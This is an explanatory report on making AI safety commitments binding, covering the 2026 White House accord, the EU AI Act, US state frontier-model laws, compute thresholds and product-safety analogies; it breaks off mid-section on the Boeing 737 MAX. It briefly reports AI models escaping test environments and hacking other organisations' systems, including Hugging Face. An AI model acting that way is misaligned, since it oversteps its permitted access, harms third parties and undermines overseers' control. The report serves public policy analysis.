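# Binding accountability for AI: enforceable safety duties, independent testing and redress

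## What makes an AI safety commitment binding

Accountability for artificial intelligence means that people outside an AI company can require it to keep its systems safe, check whether it has done so, and hold it responsible for harm. In July 2023 seven AI companies gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments on safe development, and eight more followed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The European Union and several US states have since turned some such promises into binding duties, which are legal obligations that someone other than the company can enforce. Many of these laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which legislators define by the computing power used in training, the company's revenue, or both.

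### From a promise to a duty

Suppose a company's safety policy contains the sentence "We test our models for dangerous capabilities before we release them." How much that sentence is worth to an outsider depends on six questions:

1. Who owes what, and to whom?
2. What evidence would show compliance?
3. Who checks that evidence?
4. Who can compel the company to act?
5. What does a breach cost?
6. What does a harmed person receive?

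A reader cannot tell from the sentence which models the company means, which capabilities it considers dangerous, or whether a trial with a few customers counts as a release. A duty has to define these things. Evidence might then be a test report that records the conditions and the raw results. A company can hold excellent evidence that nobody else reads, so it also matters who checks it, whether an employee, an outside firm paid by the company or a public official, and what they are allowed to see.

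An auditor who discovers that the company skipped a test can record it, but only a regulator or court with the right authority can issue a corrective order, an enforceable instruction to run the test, restrict the model or withdraw it. A company that breaches a commitment may face a fine, a lawsuit, lost customers or bad press. Redress, meaning whatever a harmed person can obtain, has to be provided for separately, because fines normally go to the state and even a heavy one can leave the injured person with nothing.

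Strictly speaking, the power to compel makes a commitment binding. The other answers determine whether the company will behave differently as a result. Even a regulator with strong powers will struggle to prove a breach of a vague duty, and a precise duty has little effect if the regulator never sees the evidence.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert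 and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The document runs to two pages, one of them for signatures, and contains four commitments, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out. Each company will:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
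- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

The four commitments make it fairly clear who owes what, and the clause on hacking is unusually concrete. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of the kind it covers. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. But the commitments leave the required level of safety open. They don't specify how capable a model must be in a field such as biology before its developer has to tighten the controls.

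Under the accord, an external auditor will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Because the company decides what is intended, a developer with weak controls could pass as long as they work as designed.

The accord originally had no dates. The White House published deadlines after officials met the six companies on 3 December, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording is softer for the board committee, which each company "will aim to" have meet by 31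 January to review compliance.

The companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is a little odd. This might work well if the auditors help shape the standards, or badly if the standards end up describing whatever the company already does. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could in time give auditors a benchmark that no single company controls. For now, auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord names no auditors, according to *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026).

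Under the four commitments, all reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none go to a public body or the public. Internal warnings may not be enough. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before one of those models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent board committee might have heard those staff, but it would still have been part of OpenAI.

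No one can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that oversees it, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October, the group still told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that did not report incidents would not have broken any rule of the accord.

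The federal government can still stop a model when some other statute happens to cover it. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. But export controls exist to keep technology out of foreign hands, and they give developers no safety standard to meet in advance. A broken public promise can also amount to deception under consumer or securities law, though an agency would have to prove that controls described as "robust" were not. Duball observes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses, when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

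The accord sets no penalty for a breach and offers nothing to people harmed by a model, who have to rely on other law. After the Hugging Face hack, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in a San Francisco court, under a California statute on computer access and fraud. They argue that OpenAI cannot avoid liability by saying its system acted autonomously.

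There is still a reasonable case for the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards it as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though with questions left open. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the signatories themselves wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had made an earlier House report's proposals obsolete. A voluntary text is quick to sign and easy to revise. If it leads six companies to hire auditors and set up board committees within four months, a later statute could build on those steps. But each company can also revise it alone when compliance becomes expensive.

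### Rules before harm and rules after it

Lawmakers can require testing, approval and safety standards before AI harms anyone, or they can provide for penalties, lawsuits and complaints afterwards. The prospect of these later consequences may also make a company careful in advance. Several US senators from both parties favor the second approach, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They want the makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses it, and they argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents.

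The economist Steven Shavell concluded in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, that neither liability nor regulation is generally enough alone. Liability has two advantages. First, a firm usually knows more than a regulator about its own risks and the cost of reducing them. A regulator without this information will set a standard too strict for some firms and too lax for others, whereas liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm and makes it pay if it chooses badly. Second, lawsuits tend to cost less to administer, since most of the expense arises only when harm occurs.

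Two other considerations favour regulation because they weaken a firm's incentive to take precautions under liability. The harm may exceed everything the firm owns, and the victims may never bring a successful case. Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by *d*. Its benefit to society is *d × H*. Suppose also that the firm is strictly liable, meaning that it must pay for harm whether or not it was careless, but that it has assets of only *A* and the chance of a successful claim is *q*. The precaution then saves the firm only *d × q × min(H, A)*, where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the two sums.

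Suppose, with invented figures, that a cyberattack would do $10 billion of damage and a precaution would cut its probability from 2% to 1%, an expected benefit to society of $100 million. A developer with $1 billion in assets and an even chance of escaping a claim would reduce its own expected losses by only $5 million. If the precaution costs $20 million, the developer would rationally skip it, even though society would gain five times the cost. A rule could correct this by requiring the precaution, provided that the regulator knows enough to write it.

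For AI, the limit on assets probably matters less for Google than for a start-up, at least until the damage becomes enormous. The knowledge problem is harder to resolve. Trump used a version of it to defend self-policing when he told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. But Shavell's reasoning treats private information as a reason for liability, and the accord includes no liability. The argument for leaving matters to the best-informed party is also much weaker for risks that the developer itself does not understand before testing, and a duty to test can produce knowledge that nobody yet has.

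Shavell therefore favoured both a regulatory minimum that covers what officials can observe and liability for dangers that only the firm can see. For the same reason, he argued that compliance with regulation should not automatically free a firm from liability. His argument applies to proposals for a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that meet a condition such as passing an audit. If the protection is complete, a developer loses much of its reason to deal with a danger that the auditor's standard has missed.

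### Developers, deployers and the size of the harm

A developer trains an AI model and makes it available. A deployer, such as a bank, an employer or a public agency, uses an AI system on or for other people. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public. The accord covers only what developers do with their models. Human Resources Director addressed its article about the accord to employers because a company that uses a signatory's model to screen job applicants has made no promises itself and is still responsible for its own hiring.

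When a bank refuses someone a loan based on an AI system's score, the bank, as deployer, holds the file, and the developer knows how the model performed in testing. The applicant may not know that a model was involved or which firm built it, and the loss may be smaller than a lawyer's fee. This is the kind of harm Shavell describes, which never reaches a court. A right to an explanation or a cheap complaint procedure can help the applicant more than a right to sue.

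Harm to one person can be far graver. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. California has since named a law on children's chatbots after him, which requires operators to assess risks before they release new products (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). OpenAI both developed and ran ChatGPT, so the family had an obvious defendant, but they still faced the difficult question of what had caused his death.

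A large-scale cyberattack may harm thousands of people and cause more damage than the responsible company can pay for. Approval before sale would not necessarily prevent such an attack, because the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed took place during testing, when there was no deployer or customer. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

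### Who has binding rules in December 2026

Only some places have binding AI safety laws, and two of the state laws below have not yet taken effect.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Binding; the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| California | SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 |
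| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027, with outside audits from 2028 |
| United Kingdom | No dedicated AI statute | General law only |
| US federal government | White House accord and an executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary |

The June order set up government evaluations of advanced models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Officials completed the evaluation framework in August but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what each party is obliged to do.

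States are regulating AI where Congress has not. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Those choices could be short-lived, because members of Congress have tried more than once to preempt, or override, state AI rules with federal law. If they succeeded without enacting federal duties, American developers would have binding obligations under the EU's AI Act but little more than the accord at home.

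## How safety duties are written and whom they cover

A legislature that wants AI companies to limit a danger can ban a particular use, set a level of risk that no model may exceed, make each company write a safety plan and follow it, or impose a general duty to prevent harm. The choice determines who decides what is safe enough, and when. The legislature decides in advance if it bans a use, whereas under a general duty a court may decide only after something has gone wrong. Laws on frontier models in Europe and the United States mostly let the companies decide first what is safe enough.

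### Four ways to write a duty

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A rule this specific is easy to follow, because an employer can tell from the text that it may not buy cameras that score how cheerful its call-centre staff look. But the European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, so it doesn't cover software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of emails. Legislators also have to think of a use before they can ban it. In the UK, a parliamentary committee recommended a ban on emotion inference only in September 2026, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

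A performance standard fixes the result and leaves the method to the company. Limits on car emissions work because an inspector can put a probe in an exhaust pipe. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill by Anthropic under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No instrument can measure the chance that a model will help to kill 50 people, so it matters a lot who has to prove the danger. Safety advocates complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

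Legislators can also require a safety framework, which is a developer's written account of how it finds, measures and limits severe risks. Several developers had published frameworks before any law required them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use these documents to specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Requiring a framework makes use of the developer's own knowledge, but like the White House accord it gives developers an incentive to make modest promises.

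British workplace law has imposed a general duty since 1974, requiring employers to ensure their employees' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". A similar duty for AI would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from their models, including kinds of harm the law does not list. Its weakness is that developers may not know whether they have done enough until a regulator or court decides.

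### General-purpose models under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and for AI systems with a particular use, such as hiring. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. These rules are fairly specific, and an official can check compliance with most of them by reading documents.

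Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The company must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The duty to mitigate is close to a general duty, since the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

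A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the company defines levels of risk in measurable terms, explains which levels it considers acceptable, and allows a safety margin. The company must not go ahead until it has reduced any unacceptable risk.

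The company therefore picks the threshold under the Code too, but the Commission can reject its choice. A developer that fully followed its own framework could still breach Article 55 if the framework left a serious risk in place. The Code is also optional. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, which probably involves more argument and less certainty.

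### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 gives the company more freedom. Ziosi and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model. All three require large developers to adopt a safety framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

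In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law.

The Illinois law shows how the framework duty works. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a late version of the bill, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. LegiScan's summary of the final bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists the same main duties. The framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages the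 risks of using its models internally. It must also explain how the developer reviews all this before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.

The Illinois text defines catastrophic risk, but the developer sets the thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The text defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

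Suppose one company promises extra safeguards once its model can help a biology graduate through a dangerous laboratory procedure. A rival promises them only once its model can guide a novice through building a finished weapon. Both then build models that can help the graduate but not the novice. The rival can legally release its model without extra safeguards. If the first company does the same, it breaks its own framework and therefore the law, even though the two models are equally dangerous.

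A large developer in Illinois will also be in breach if it publishes no framework, leaves out a required subject, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Choosing a lenient threshold is not a breach, and the developer can relax a threshold later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication exposes the change to journalists, customers and legislators, which may deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it gives the attorney general little basis for enforcement.

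The states differ in some details. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois will require an annual independent audit, unlike California and New York. Illinois's framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But from January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

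Few major developers can avoid these laws by moving. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have effectively set a national standard.

### How technical standards fill in a vague duty

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, show what can go wrong when a law relies on details others have yet to write. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The organisation that deploys it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor its performance.

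A technical standard can specify what accuracy is appropriate for a tool that ranks job applicants, which the Act does not. It might set out which error rates the developer should measure, whether to measure them separately for men and women, how large a test sample to use and what to record. In the EU, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A company can use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

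The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and companies argued that they could not prepare for requirements that nobody had spelled out. The Commission largely accepted this argument and proposed a delay. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that came into force in July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that already have their own EU safety rules.

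The delay was hard to avoid once the standards were late, but it gave the companies involved an incentive to work slowly on standards. Industry experts do much of the work on standards committees, and their employers gain time if the work is slow. The duties on general-purpose models avoided this problem because the Code of Practice was ready just before they began to apply in August 2025. In the American states, a framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. None of the three laws makes a particular standard compulsory, so a late standard does not delay the duties.

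### Applying the thresholds to three developers

All of these laws use training computation to decide which models are advanced enough to regulate. They count arithmetic operations, such as a single multiplication. In AI training these are usually floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The three state laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test.

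A common estimate of the computation in a model's initial training is

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text that it processes in training. Imagine a start-up called Birch that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. This takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American threshold. Birch then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model improves by trial and reward. The total is now 1.11 × 10²⁶. Because the state laws count reinforcement learning, Birch has trained a frontier model.

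Two other invented companies, Alder and Cedar, complete the comparison.

| Developer | Training operations | Revenue in the previous year | California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4 billion | All duties, including the framework | Systemic-risk duties |
| Birch | 1.11 × 10²⁶ | $40 million | Basic transparency reports, incident reports and a ban on misleading statements | Systemic-risk duties |
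| Cedar | 6 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | None | Systemic-risk duties |

New York applies the same $500 million revenue threshold to its framework duty. If Alder bought Birch, Birch would itself become a large developer, because the revenue test includes affiliates. Cedar has five times Alder's revenue but no duties under the state laws, because the revenue test applies only to developers that have passed the computing threshold. If Cedar has found a more efficient way to train, its model may be as capable and as dangerous as Alder's.

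### Capable models below the threshold

Anthropic turned out to have models like Cedar's. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the same figure. Outside estimates had typically been too high, which is a problem for any regulator that relies on them to determine which models its law covers.

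If Anthropic's figure had left out reinforcement learning, some of the models might still have passed the legal threshold. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes training after the initial stage. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, notes that the statement covers only "most" models, so larger ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10²⁶.

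One model above the threshold would be enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer, but its other models could still fall outside these duties. In the Illinois text, the framework applies to the developer's frontier models, and the developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. Neither duty would cover a Claude model that needed 8 × 10²⁵ operations, even if it were good at writing malware. Anthropic might voluntarily include such a model in its framework.

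The laws also count operations differently:

- The California and Illinois laws include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's amended law follows California's definition. The state definitions cover integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot escape by switching to another kind of arithmetic.
- The EU counts the cumulative floating-point operations used for training. A recital in the AI Act, which guides its interpretation, explains that this includes generating synthetic data, meaning training material that another AI model produces.

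Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can push a developer's total over a legal threshold. A model with a trillion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so producing ten trillion tokens of training data would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a developer then used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a new model on that data. The EU's method counts both amounts, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The state laws do not mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total is only 9 × 10²⁵, which is below their threshold.

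It's also unclear whether the duties cover a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model. The state definitions count the original training run towards the model's total computing power, which might make the result a frontier model, but they define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer uses in training. The Commission's guidelines are clearer. A firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

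The simplest fix would be a lower threshold. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses 10²⁵ operations, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He argues that the costs would fall on smaller developers and could help better-funded laboratories compete. He also says leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, since several leading Claude models must be less than ten times above the cutoff. Sacks's concern about cost is harder to dismiss, since Crowell & Moring cite a projection that more than 200 models will exceed even 10²⁶ operations by 2030, compared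 with a handful today.

Any fixed compute threshold also becomes a poorer measure of capability as training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that recent advances might let a developer use only 10²⁶ operations to train a model as capable as one that previously needed 3 × 10²⁶. Another advance of that size would put an equally capable model well below the American threshold.

Legislators could instead regulate models according to what they can do. This would target the danger itself, but somebody would have to test every plausible model to learn whether the law applied, and developers would have a reason to prefer low scores. The tests may not be good enough either. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect of them. Developers also justify releases partly by showing that a model falls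 short of a dangerous level, and fewer tests are now hard enough to show this, according to the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

Pretraining loss might be a cheaper measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training, with lower loss meaning better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network.

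Company-based thresholds avoid most of these measurement problems. A regulator can check revenue or research spending in a firm's accounts, and a developer cannot escape its duties by training more efficiently. With a spending threshold, Cedar would have duties for all its advanced models, including those it used only internally. But Birch would probably fall below the threshold. A small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's, especially if anyone can download it.

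The EU's combination seems the most robust of the existing approaches. A computation threshold serves as a simple first filter. A company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. This discretion makes the law less predictable for companies near the threshold. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature has to act on them. In Illinois, the state agency's first report with recommended updates is not due until January 2029.

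### The British proposal for a duty to prevent harm

The UK has no legislation on frontier AI, so its Parliament can still choose among all four kinds of duty. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November and identifies ten gaps in British law and policy:

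1. no definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds;
2. no statutory power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of safety claims;
4. too few controls on training, containment and internal use before release;
5. no safety evidence before release;
6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
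9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee suggests that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary, alongside targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It observes that frontier AI can serve many purposes, which makes a complete list of forbidden uses hard to write, and that the technology is advancing faster than governments' ability to manage it. Both observations support a broad duty, which would apply to a new danger as soon as it appeared. In evidence to the UK Parliament, the government similarly said that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where AI is heading.

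Such a duty would also cover the companies that shape the models. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot a risk. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This is usually the developer if the flaw is deep inside a model, but it may be a council if the council uses a sound model to make decisions the model was never meant for.

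The main objection is that a broad duty leaves firms unsure what they must do. If a developer's tests show that its new model gives hackers some help, though not much, the developer could release it as it is, filter certain answers, restrict it to vetted customers or wait. A duty to prevent harm does not specify which of these is enough. The developer loses customers to a bolder rival if it does too much, but it may face a penalty if it does too little, and a judge who already knows about the attack may find the danger more obvious than it looked beforehand. Large companies can pay lawyers to estimate the risk, while small ones may stay out of the market. This matters particularly for the UK because, as the committee acknowledges, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Some of them might avoid the British market because of the uncertainty.

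British workplace law suggests a partial answer. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that "reasonably practicable" requires an employer to weigh the risk against the cost, time and trouble of a precaution. The employer may omit the precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Official codes of practice then describe what this means for particular kinds of work. An employer can depart from a code, but if prosecuted, it must show that it met its duty another way. A British AI law could combine a general duty with codes in the same way. If the committee's first gap were filled, developers would know which harms and levels of risk the codes should address.

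The analogy is limited. By 1949, mine owners had generations of accidents to learn from and knew roughly what it cost to shore up a tunnel. An AI developer often cannot say whether a safeguard will halve the chance of a catastrophe or not reduce it at all, so it has little basis for the weighing. In the early years, developers would depend heavily on the codes to know what the duty required, and the EU's experience with high-risk systems shows how easily a government can postpone a duty when the guidance is late. The committee is also right that a general duty would not be enough on its own. It would not give the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models with their developers' voluntary cooperation, a right to see a model before release, and it would not give any official the power to stop one.

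## Approval, self-certification and recall: models from product safety

Governments already control the sale of medicines, aircraft and cars in three main ways. A public authority can examine each new product and approve it. An accredited private body can certify it. Or the maker can declare that the product meets the rules and start selling, while the state tests samples and orders recalls. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called in October 2026 for an approval system like the one for American drugs. Current law treats most AI systems much more like American cars, which manufacturers certify themselves.

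### Three routes to market

Before an American drug company tests a new drug on people, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results with a trial plan. It can begin if the agency does not object within 30 days. Early trials mainly test safety and dose in small groups. Later ones compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in hundreds or thousands of patients. FDA scientists then review the data, and inspectors often visit the factory. For most new drugs, the agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, but the trials usually take several years.

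A drug company has to prove that a drug is safe and effective for a stated use. It needs further approval to market the drug for another disease or to change manufacturing in a way that could affect quality. Before 1962, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. Congress reversed that default after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, and a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

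Aircraft go through a similar process at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The maker and the agency agree which rules apply and how to show compliance, and the maker then carries out the analyses, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA says certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years. A maker that alters an existing design can apply to amend the old certificate, and unaffected parts can often stay under older rules.

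For riskier medical devices, such as heart valves, the EU leaves the approval decision to a notified body, a private organisation designated by a national authority. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays it. The notified body reviews the design and the clinical evidence, inspects the manufacturer's quality system and issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The manufacturer must supply the proof and get the body's agreement before making a substantial change. In European Commission surveys, notified bodies have typically reported that the process takes 13 to 18 months.

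An American carmaker can sell vehicles without prior approval. It tests them against federal safety standards and attaches a label certifying that they comply. It can change the design if it certifies the new version. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some models from dealers and tests them. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. If the maker refuses, the agency can order a recall, but it has to prove the defect in court if the maker contests the order.

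This can be slow even when the repair is quick. The agency began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent out the fix as a software update. Most owners did not have to visit a garage, but the old software had stayed in use for 28 months after the investigation began. Four months after the recall, the agency opened a second investigation into whether the update was good enough.

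### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. Boeing staff did much of this work on the 737 MAX, which the company presented as an amended version of an aircraft from the 1960s. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

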